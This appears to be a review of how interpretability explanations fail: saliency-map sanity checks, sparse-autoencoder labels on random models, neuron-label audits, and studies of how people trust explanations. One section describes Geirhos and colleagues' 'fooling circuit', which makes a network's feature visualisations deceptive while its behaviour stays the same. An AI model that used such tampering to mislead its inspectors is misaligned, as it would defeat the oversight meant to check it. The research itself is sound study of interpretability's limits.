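In the first task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. On whole digits, its guided backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network. In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy, and each network's maps highlighted the object it needed. In the third, they put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the correct answer. A network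 trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In their examples, its maps highlighted only the espresso, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both pictures.

Guided backpropagation can be sensitive to the network, so Adebayo and colleagues' description of it as independent of the model was too general. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass the test when the tasks are suitable, and that the test is then too weak to choose between them. They tested only these two methods and did not repeat the random-label experiment.

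Their objection matters less for someone looking at a single map. When the input is an ordinary photograph of one bird, that person still cannot tell whether the map highlights the bird because the network relied on it or because the method traces outlines. Yona and Greenfeld could recognise a correct map only because they had designed the tasks and knew which object the network needed.

### Altering a network to change its pictures

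A saliency map explains one decision, while a feature visualisation is meant to show what a unit responds to in general. To make one, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. The resulting image may contain something like feathers or fur, though in experiments people often struggle to make sense of these images.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered trained networks to change their feature visualisations without changing the networks' behaviour. This was possible because feature visualisations look very different from photographs, even while they are still being generated, so a network can process the two differently.

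Their first method adds what they call a fooling circuit. Let *F* be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and *D* that of a unit that responds to donuts. A small added classifier outputs *E* = 1 for a natural photograph and *E* = 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant *k*, the circuit amounts to

*B* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*)
*C* = ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*))
*A* = *B* + *C*.

With *k* = 100, a photograph of a feather might give *F* = 8 and *D* = 0. *E* is 1 for the photograph, so *B* is zero, *C* is 8, and the new unit *A* behaves exactly like the feather unit. During visualisation *E* is 0, so *C* is zero and *A* equals *D*. The program then produces an image of a donut, although *A* does not respond to donuts in photographs.

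Geirhos and colleagues added a classifier that separates natural images from visualisations to Inception-V1, an older image-recognition network, and gave every unit in the last layer the visualisation of another unit. They could also make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the added classifier occasionally mistook one kind of image for the other. Their second method needs no classifier. It adds units that stay inactive unless the activation is higher than any observed on natural images, as it usually is for visualisations. This made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of another network almost identical, without changing that network's accuracy.

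Such tampering may be rare in practice. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a company hiding something from a regulator, and say they do not know whether this could become realistic. They therefore also examined an unaltered Inception-V1. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known class, so a good visualisation of the "cat" unit should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They scaled the similarity of these activations so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and two photographs of different classes scored 0. Through about the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0, so a cat visualisation resembled photographs of cats no more than photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

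Geirhos and colleagues accept that some difference in the earliest layers is not a serious problem, since a synthetic image could have unusual colours and textures and still show a cat. But they expected more similarity in the middle layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. They conclude that the visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images, and recommend using them to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

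They also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from the extremes of a unit's activation. If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10 and a person has seen the images that produce the lowest and highest values, guessing 5 for every other image is never off by more than 5. Without further knowledge of the unit, no rule based on those two images can guarantee a smaller error, because another possible unit has the same extremes and behaves quite differently in between. This is a worst-case result, and real units may be more predictable. Still, labels written from top examples have a similar weakness. Nothing in the strongest examples for the "buffer" feature suggested that it also responded to "Buffy".

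### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, brought the null test to feature labels. A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models. It first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that is the same every time the token occurs, and then passes it through a series of layers. Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the activations of each model in five versions:

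- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with every weight replaced by random numbers of a similar size to the originals;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, wrote a label for each of 100 features sampled from each SAE, then took the fuzzing test. Its score was the probability that it ranked a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model studied, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers. The control scored close to 0.5. Detection scores followed the same pattern.

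The gap between label scores for trained and randomised models was wider for small models, where labels for the randomised versions scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues (2023) had also found that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The results therefore depend on the model, and Heap and colleagues claim only that the scores can fail to distinguish trained from random models, not that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

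Many of the labels for the random models were probably close to true. In one model with random layers, the explainer wrote a label about adjectives of size for a feature whose top examples all had the word "small" marked. A reviewer who approved that label would be roughly right about what activates the feature, and would be mistaken only if they concluded that training had taught the model something about size.

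Random layers can produce such features because they scramble a token's embedding in the same way each time. Suppose an activation *x* is a combination of a few directions, *x* = *Dz*, where most entries of *z* are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but not the sparse list *z*, so an SAE may be able to recover it. Heap and colleagues found support in small artificial examples for both this explanation and another, that random networks make their inputs sparser. They leave open which effect matters more. Neither effect would produce such features in the control, where a token has no consistent embedding.

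Other labels for the random models were worse. One feature's top examples had "Stark" marked, as in Starkville, Tony Stark and a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions, but the explainer labelled it as nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. Another feature activated on "trainers" in sentences about tennis coaches, running shoes and simulators, but its label began with people who train others. A reviewer who looked at the marked words would have a good chance of catching both errors. But the explainer also wrote some strange labels for the trained model, and Heap and colleagues print too few examples to show whether bad labels were more common for the random models.

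Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If *p*ᵢ is the share of activation that falls on token *i*, the spread is the entropy −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. In bits, it is 0 for a feature that activates only on "small" and 3 for one that activates equally on eight different words. In the trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features respond to more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it tended to stay low. Averaging the label scores also hid the fact that some features with a wide spread in the trained model had high-scoring labels, while such features in the random models generally had low-scoring ones.

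The choice of test items also makes it easy for labels of single-word features to score well. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses a version of detection with 14 texts per feature. Ten are random and 4 activate the feature. Random texts rarely contain a particular word such as "small", so even a label that is much too broad can separate the two groups. A scorer that always answered "no" would be right on 10 of the 14 texts, or 71%.

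### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions, one for each feature, at random and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder at random and trained only the decoder and each feature's activation threshold. In a third, the decoder's directions could move at most about 37 degrees from their random starting points. They report label scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

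These labels may be largely accurate too. Only some inputs have high values even along a random direction, and in a trained language model those inputs probably share something that an explainer can describe. The high scores do not show that the model uses that direction.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. Some features were much more common than others. Four types of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. In an easier version, where all features were equally common, the fourth type recovered nearly all of them and the other three recovered almost none. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well without recovering most of the true features.

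*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that label scores can also be high for SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2. However, the features of these SAEs did not reappear when the researchers retrained them from a different random start. Testing whether features reappear may therefore reveal a problem that label scores miss, but a reviewer cannot do this from a label and a few excerpts because it requires training more SAEs.

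### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. With 1,000 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will appear significant by chance. An explainer that can choose among many possible patterns can likewise find some that fit by chance.

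*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for cases in which a full analysis explains a system that has no relevant mechanism. Its simplest example is a randomly initialised BERT, a language model from Google. Some components of the model's activations correlate with whether a film review is positive or negative, but correcting for multiple tests removes such weak results. In harder cases, the results are well above chance but no better than those from a random network.

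The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on *B* random networks and compute

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) ÷ (*B* + 1).

If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08. If none do, it is about 0.01.

Three experiments applied this test to probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed only at the middle layers. The third experiment used probes on a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through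 random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones.

Despite these failures, the trained BERT may still have contained information about sentiment or grammar. Much of that information is in the words themselves, and some survives random layers, as with Heap and colleagues' single-word features. A probe that does better than guessing shows that the information is present, but it has to be compared with a random network to show whether training added to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats confusing these two claims as a different kind of failure from statistical error.

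Researchers could test label scores in the same way, but each random network would need its own SAE. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, just under 0.05. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor to train an SAE, so training 20 would take about 240 hours, plus the time to write and score labels.

### From networks to people

None of these experiments measured how often people accept a meaningless explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly leaves studies of what people understand outside its framework. In some cases, though, a null test shows a limit on how well any viewer could tell a meaningful explanation from a meaningless one. The two X-ray maps were virtually indistinguishable, so someone who sees only the maps must approve them equally often. That person's sensitivity, *d*′, is then zero, whether they accept both maps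 or reject both.

When the outputs differ, even the limit no longer applies. Some viewers of the integrated gradients maps might notice the changed signs, and some reviewers might notice that "Stark" was the marked word in every example, but only an experiment with people can show how many would.

For feature labels, such an experiment would also need an appropriate control. Labels from a model with random weights are poor test cases for confabulation because many of them are true. Heap and colleagues' control is more suitable because its features follow no consistent word or topic, so a specific label about either would be false.

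## Audits of explanations that had looked right

An auditor retests explanations that somebody has already accepted, usually with evidence the first reviewer lacked. This measures the share of accepted explanations that are faulty, which differs from the false acceptance rate, the share of faulty explanations that are accepted. In the hypothetical review of 100 labels, an auditor who tested only the approved labels would find 31% of them faulty, but would have to test the rejected labels as well to find the false acceptance rate of 60%. Audits also seldom include a record of why a reviewer accepted an explanation, so an auditor can show that it was wrong and often work out what made it look right, but can rarely tell whether its coherence swayed the reviewer.

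### One neuron and three patterns

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) checked their own first impressions of what neurons in BERT respond to. BERT's last layer represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each position in the list as a neuron. To find out what a neuron responded to, they sorted a large collection of sentences by the neuron's value and read the ten with the highest values.

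The first test ran 164,246 questions from Quora through the model. The questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs, including one by Eric Clapton and one by Johnny Cash, so "song titles" would have been a natural label. But when the same model was given 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for neuron 221 described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a sample from novels, the top sentences had characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

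To see how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences, each set drawn from one of four collections. A set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a mix of all 768 neurons in random proportions), or sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not how the sentences had been chosen. A property counted as a pattern if at least three of the ten sentences shared it.

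| Ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Picked at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, so neuron 221 was not unusual.

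The sets of random sentences come closest to a control for the annotators. About a third of individual judgements on these sets reported a pattern. The lenient definition of a pattern helps to explain this. A property that holds for one sentence in ten will appear in at least three of ten random sentences 7% of the time, and if annotators can choose among 20 such properties, all independent, at least one will qualify 77% of the time. The patterns in random sets covered fewer sentences, about five on average, compared with about seven for neurons and random directions.

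Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT represents sentences. It gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so they form clusters. The sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours, which tend to share a topic. The researchers found that these sentences resembled their nearest neighbours more closely when annotators had found a pattern among them than when they had not. This makes clustering a likely cause but does not show how much of the illusion it explains.

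Each collection also occupies its own region of BERT's space, and a simple classifier could usually identify which one a sentence came from. The outermost cluster may contain questions about songs in one collection and events with dates in another. A few unusual sentences were among the top ten for many neurons, including a Quora question about a word in a Dr. Dre song, which was in the top ten for 56. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of sentences.

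The researchers also suggest that some patterns came from the annotators' overactive imaginations. The number of patterns reported per direction ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 across the six annotators, though part of this difference may be because they did not all judge the same sets.

Only this last cause involves a failure of human judgement, and the study cannot separate it from the others. An annotator who says that the top Quora questions are about songs describes them correctly. The mistake is assuming that the neuron responds to songs in general, and a careful reader with only one collection would probably make it too. Reading the top sentences from a second collection guards against this mistake better than reading the first ones more critically.

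The neurons still had some meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each collection into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then counted how often common words appeared in each group. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation in all four collections, far more than chance would produce. The top ten sentences were a poor way to find such trends.

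### GPT-4's best labels for GPT-2 XL

In 2023, Huang and colleagues audited 300 of OpenAI's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. These labels had automated scores in the top 0.6% of the set, but no person had approved them.

Their observational test checks whether a neuron activates on the inputs that fit its label and on no others. To measure precision, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron activated and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid and removed the rest, along with any ambiguous ones. They then combined precision *P* and recall *R* into a single number,

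F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

The labels had a mean precision of 0.64, a mean recall of 0.50 and a mean F1 of 0.56. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, F1 was zero, so the labels were much better than chance.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001", which shows how their test differs from OpenAI's. The label has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67, which is above the average in the audit. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", OpenAI's test has a 99.5% chance of including no such excerpt, and it can then give the label a perfect score. Huang and colleagues take their test items from the label, so about half of them contain "2001" and the error is obvious.

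Among the 300 labels, the correlation between F1 and OpenAI's score was −0.1, so a label with a score of 0.95 was no safer to trust than one with 0.82. The score may still be useful over a wider range, because all of these labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations within such a narrow range are usually weak.

The observational test is stricter than OpenAI's in another way, because it counts any activation above zero. OpenAI claimed only that a label scoring above 0.8 accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Such a label could still have poor recall if the neuron also responds weakly to other things.

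Some of the errors would be hard to guess from the label. One neuron had a label about small or minor changes, but it activated about as strongly on "major" and "enormous". Huang and colleagues looked at 100 labels with recall errors and found at least six that missed an opposite in this way. The "days of the week" neuron also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed had no "on" before them. The preceding "on" can't fully explain its behavior, though, because it did activate on "every Wednesday evening". More often, a neuron responded to a second, coherent topic unrelated to its label.

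Labels can also be too vague to test fairly. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Someone who approves this label may interpret it differently from the auditor who later tests it.

The researchers' intervention test measured whether the network uses what the label describes. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its value in that prompt with its value from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001". The researchers built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, locations and other common concepts. In each task, they swapped the values of the neurons whose labels best matched the concept and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

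On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random, except when the labels were about numbers, where they did better. Neurons whose measured activations tracked the concept had a far larger effect, so the network did contain neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels were a poor way to find them. Even these neurons worked in groups of hundreds. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so even an accurate label for one neuron might not help predict the model's output.

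### Features that stay inactive on matching text

Researchers have since moved from neurons to SAE features, which were meant to respond to fewer unrelated concepts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether features activate on new text that resembles their activating examples. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples for a feature, asked it to write ten similar texts and counted how many activated the feature. This is similar to measuring precision, but it doesn't rely on a written label that might be wrong.

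Most features did well. Of the 1,347 with an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. The researchers had already excluded rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. They note that this may favour simpler features.

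One cause of such gaps is feature absorption. Kim and colleagues describe this as a feature seeming to track a concept but having arbitrary exceptions where another feature activates instead. For example, if one feature responds to mathematics and another to algebra, the SAE can use fewer features at once by leaving the mathematics feature inactive on text about algebra. The mathematics feature's activating examples would not reveal this gap.

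Tian and colleagues also had annotators compare new texts with a feature's activating examples, without telling them whether each text had activated the feature. The annotators rated 79% of the 62 texts that had not activated it "indistinguishable" from the examples, and 83% of the 24 that had. Treating that rating as a "yes" gives a *d*′ of about 0.15, compared with 1.03 for the reviewer in the hypothetical table. These annotators were judging resemblance and had no label to approve, but the result suggests that a reviewer would rarely find this fault by reading alone and would have to run the new texts through the model.

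### One label for many features

Even a true label may not be specific enough to identify the feature it describes. McCann counted how often human experts had reused labels in a public set of 722 SAE features. The experts used only 235 different labels, and they gave the most common one, "plural nouns", to 101 features. Of the 722 features, 593 (82.1%) shared a label with at least one other feature, and 291 (40.3%) shared one with at least nine others.

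McCann also expresses the loss in bits. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits, which is the information in nine or ten yes-or-no questions. A label shared by *n* features leaves log₂ *n* bits unresolved, so the average loss is

Σ (*n*/722) log₂ *n*,

summed over all the labels. This comes to 2.85 bits, as if the reader still had to choose among about seven features. "Plural nouns" alone contributes 0.93 bits, a third of the total. The exact figures need some caution, because McCann gives 470 features for one model and 277 for the other, and the single duplicate he mentions does not explain how these became 722.

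Descriptive collision, McCann's name for different features getting the same label, overlaps with label inaccuracy more than he suggests by treating them as separate problems. If a label had perfect precision and recall for two features, both would activate on exactly the same inputs. But the experts noted that one "plural nouns" feature activates in algebra and another in scientific text. The label is therefore too broad for both, and testing them on a near miss, such as a plural noun in a recipe, would show this.

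Different features can also share a label that is exactly right for each of them. Of the 106 labels that the experts used more than once, 60 covered features in at least two layers. Suppose an early feature and a late one both activate on every plural noun, but only the late one makes the model more likely to write "are". A test that uses only the label and the activations must give both features the same score. A reviewer can correctly approve "plural nouns" for both and still be unable to tell them apart.

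How much repeated labels matter depends on how they are used. Researchers can always refer to a feature by its layer and number, and McCann accepts that it may be useful for a model to represent the same concept several times. The experts also knew that their labels were incomplete. They wrote notes for 70 features, and 39 of the notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". McCann expects language models to reuse labels even more often than people do, but he has not measured this. Exact repeats may be rarer in longer, machine-written labels, even when two labels mean the same thing.

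As a remedy, he proposes showing a scorer one text that activates the feature and another that activates only a similar feature, then checking whether the label helps the scorer tell them apart. The label "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 if it fit both features equally well. He has not yet tried this on real features.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce results from Anthropic using open SAEs for Llama 3.1. They extracted features and changed the model's output by strengthening them, but they found it hard to distinguish features with similar themes, and the changes in output depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. Anthropic's researchers had used such changes to check whether their labels were right, but if the changes are this fragile, a few successful demonstrations are weak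 support for a label.

### A disputed illusion

Researchers do not always agree on what makes an explanation wrong. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined activation patching, which is related to Huang and colleagues' intervention test. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves the activation of one component and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to carry the location. Researchers can also replace only the part of the activation along one direction. Makelov and colleagues argue that this narrower patch can succeed even when the model does not use that direction.

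Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x*. It computes three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. Yet patching along an equal mixture of these two directions works perfectly. If the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). This activates the normally dormant pathway through the second value, so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

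"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?" describes a misleading result in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John hands something to, the model continues with "Mary". The researchers searched one layer for a direction that carries the order of the names. Patching along the best one reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference. They concluded that the layer only appeared to carry the order of the names.

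In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion". They think these effects reflect how networks spread information over many units, and directions that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also fail the test. In the copying network, for example, the third hidden value carries the input, but when the part of that direction that cannot affect the output is removed, the patch from 5 produces 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

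That calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, makes the output 5 again. The same is true of the supposedly illusory direction, so the test cannot separate the two in this small network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial there, because describing the hidden values in different coordinates can reverse the two directions' roles. Their case rests more on GPT-2, where they argue that layers are natural units and found such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

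Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 and agreed with Makelov and colleagues that the layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names. The two groups disagree about whether the patch had ever looked successful. Makelov and colleagues consider a 46.7% drop in the model's preference a substantial effect for a single component. Wu and colleagues instead measure how often the answer changes from "Mary" to "John". This happened in about 4% of cases, which they would have considered a failure from the start.

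## Experiments on explanations of model decisions

Audits rarely show why people accept wrong explanations. To find out, researchers have to control who sees which explanation and compare the results. They have mostly done this with explanations of a model's decisions, such as why it classed a film review as negative, and seldom with feature labels. Some of these experiments test whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do, while others test whether it persuades them to accept a wrong answer.

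### Predicting a model's output

A model is simulatable when a person can predict its output on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used simulatability to test five kinds of explanation. The test distinguishes explanations that help people predict the model from those that only convince them, because someone who learns nothing from a convincing explanation will predict no better than before.

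The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others with one that used a person's records to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Ten students took part twice, with different data and a different kind of explanation the second time.

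In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the network's predictions, then predicted the network's output for new examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input and the network's prediction for it, then predicted the network's output for an edited version of the input. They then answered again with an explanation of the original prediction.

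Both tests were hard to pass without understanding the network. The network misclassified half of the inputs, so a student who always gave the true label would do no better than guessing. Students also never saw an explanation of the output they had to predict, because one of the methods, LIME, states the predicted probability and would have revealed the answer.

| Method | What the student sees | Rating, reviews | Rating, income | Change in accuracy, reviews | Change in accuracy, income |
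|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Five influential words or facts, with weights | 4.78 | 5.36 | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | A rule that makes the prediction very likely | 3.86 | 4.99 | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | A similar example and the words that matter | 4.45 | 4.20 | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | Small edits that end up changing the prediction | 3.85 | 4.61 | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Composite | A combination of the other four | 4.47 | 5.10 | +3.8 | +0.3 |

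Only two of Hase and Bansal's 20 comparisons showed a gain larger than its margin of error. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, with a margin of 8.8. Prototype raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6, on the two kinds of data combined. With 20 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The other margins were just as wide, so some other methods may have helped too.

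Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system made its prediction. On the income data, the Composite explanations came second in the ratings but last in measured benefit. LIME came first in both, so the ratings were still of some use for comparing the methods.

The main test of the ratings used individual answers in counterfactual simulation. If students could recognise a useful explanation, they should have predicted more accurately when they rated the explanation highly. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income. Both ranges include zero, but they also include effects large enough to matter. If accuracy rose by 5 points with each one-point increase in rating, students would be about 30 points more accurate with explanations they rated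 7 than with those they rated 1. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict accuracy, but they note that this does not prove the two are unrelated.

One example shows how an explanation can seem reasonable without helping people predict a network's output. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the explanation from the Anchor method was the single word "bittersweet". Students had to predict the output for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave no guidance. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct.

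### Changing a model's output

Predicting a model's output may be too hard for people who have seen only a few examples, so Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) added an easier task in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. They recruited 173 crowdworkers, about 25 per group, to work with models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants guessed the model's answer, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence without changing what the review said about the stay. Some groups saw explanations during practice, but none did during the test.

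No explanation clearly improved the guesses. With BERT, accuracy was 57.1% without explanations and between 55.7% and 60.5% with them. One kind of explanation did help with the editing. The researchers trained a simple model to imitate BERT and listed the 20 words that pushed this model most strongly towards each answer. Participants who had practised with these lists, along with highlights in the text, changed BERT's answer for 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for the group without explanations. The LIME group changed it for 7.7%, which was not clearly different from the result without explanations.

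People followed LIME's highlights more than the others, even though LIME's did not help them. In 67% of cases, the first word they replaced was in the most strongly highlighted fifth of the text, compared with 47% and 51% for two other kinds of highlight.

LIME explains one decision at a time, while the word lists describe what the model does across all reviews. Feature labels also make general claims, so this result is encouraging for them. But the lists had to be accurate enough to work, and participants could test their ideas on the model as they practised.

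### Explanations with little or no content

People comply more readily with a request that comes with a reason, even if the reason conveys no information. Eiband and Buschek (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether the same effect occurs with software. Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations. One group received no explanations, one received real explanations, and one received "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content. An invented example is "We recommend this meal because our algorithm selected it for you."

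In an experiment by Eiband and colleagues, empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as real ones. If the groups were the same size, each had ten people, and the margin of error for comparing two of them was almost 0.9 standard deviations. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a real difference, and the researchers say only that empty explanations "may" have this effect. Equal trust also wouldn't show that people prefer coherent explanations, since people who ignored both kinds would trust them equally.

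*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) describes an image-classification experiment in which participants underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. The same distrust could also produce a plausibility bias in label review.

Other experiments found no effect or the opposite effect. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked. People given these explanations were less likely to follow the AI than people given none. Participants tended to go with their own intuition.

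*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) reports that explaining individual predictions did not seem to change how much people trusted them, or to help people trust the right ones. It also reinterprets an earlier study by Lai and Tan, in which explanations improved people's decisions. In this interpretation, the explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong, and decisions improved because the AI was much better at the task than the participants.

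### Arguments for wrong answers

Recent experiments use explanations written by language models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) cites two of them as evidence that people find a model's explanations of its own decisions persuasive even when the decision is wrong. In both experiments, however, the researchers gave the model an answer to argue for. The model had made no decision for the argument to describe, so the experiments measure how people respond to a good argument for a wrong answer, not whether they believe a false account of how a network made a decision.

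*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 everyday questions, each with the correct answer and a wrong one. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote arguments for and against each answer. People then rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), giving 3,000 ratings.

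Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points on one set of questions and 0.45 on the other, compared with ratings from an earlier study without arguments. They also lowered the ratings of correct answers, by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become less sure of an obvious fact when someone argues for it. The gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 to 1.03 points on the first set and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the second.

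Some of these changes may reflect differences between the raters in the two studies. Comparisons within the new ratings avoid this problem and show a larger effect. Wrong answers scored 0.90 to 0.96 points higher with a supporting argument than with an opposing one.

A higher rating is sometimes reasonable. A dropped glass might bounce if it lands on a rubber mat, so an argument that mentions the mat gives people some reason to raise their rating. Even with supporting arguments, the wrong answers averaged below 3, the score for "plausible".

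Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 answers each to questions from a range of academic subjects. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, and all came with explanations from a language model. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on. They based about 65% of the ratings on the explanation. Among these, wrong answers averaged 4.53 and right ones 4.59, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on a persuasive explanation cannot tell that the answer is wrong.

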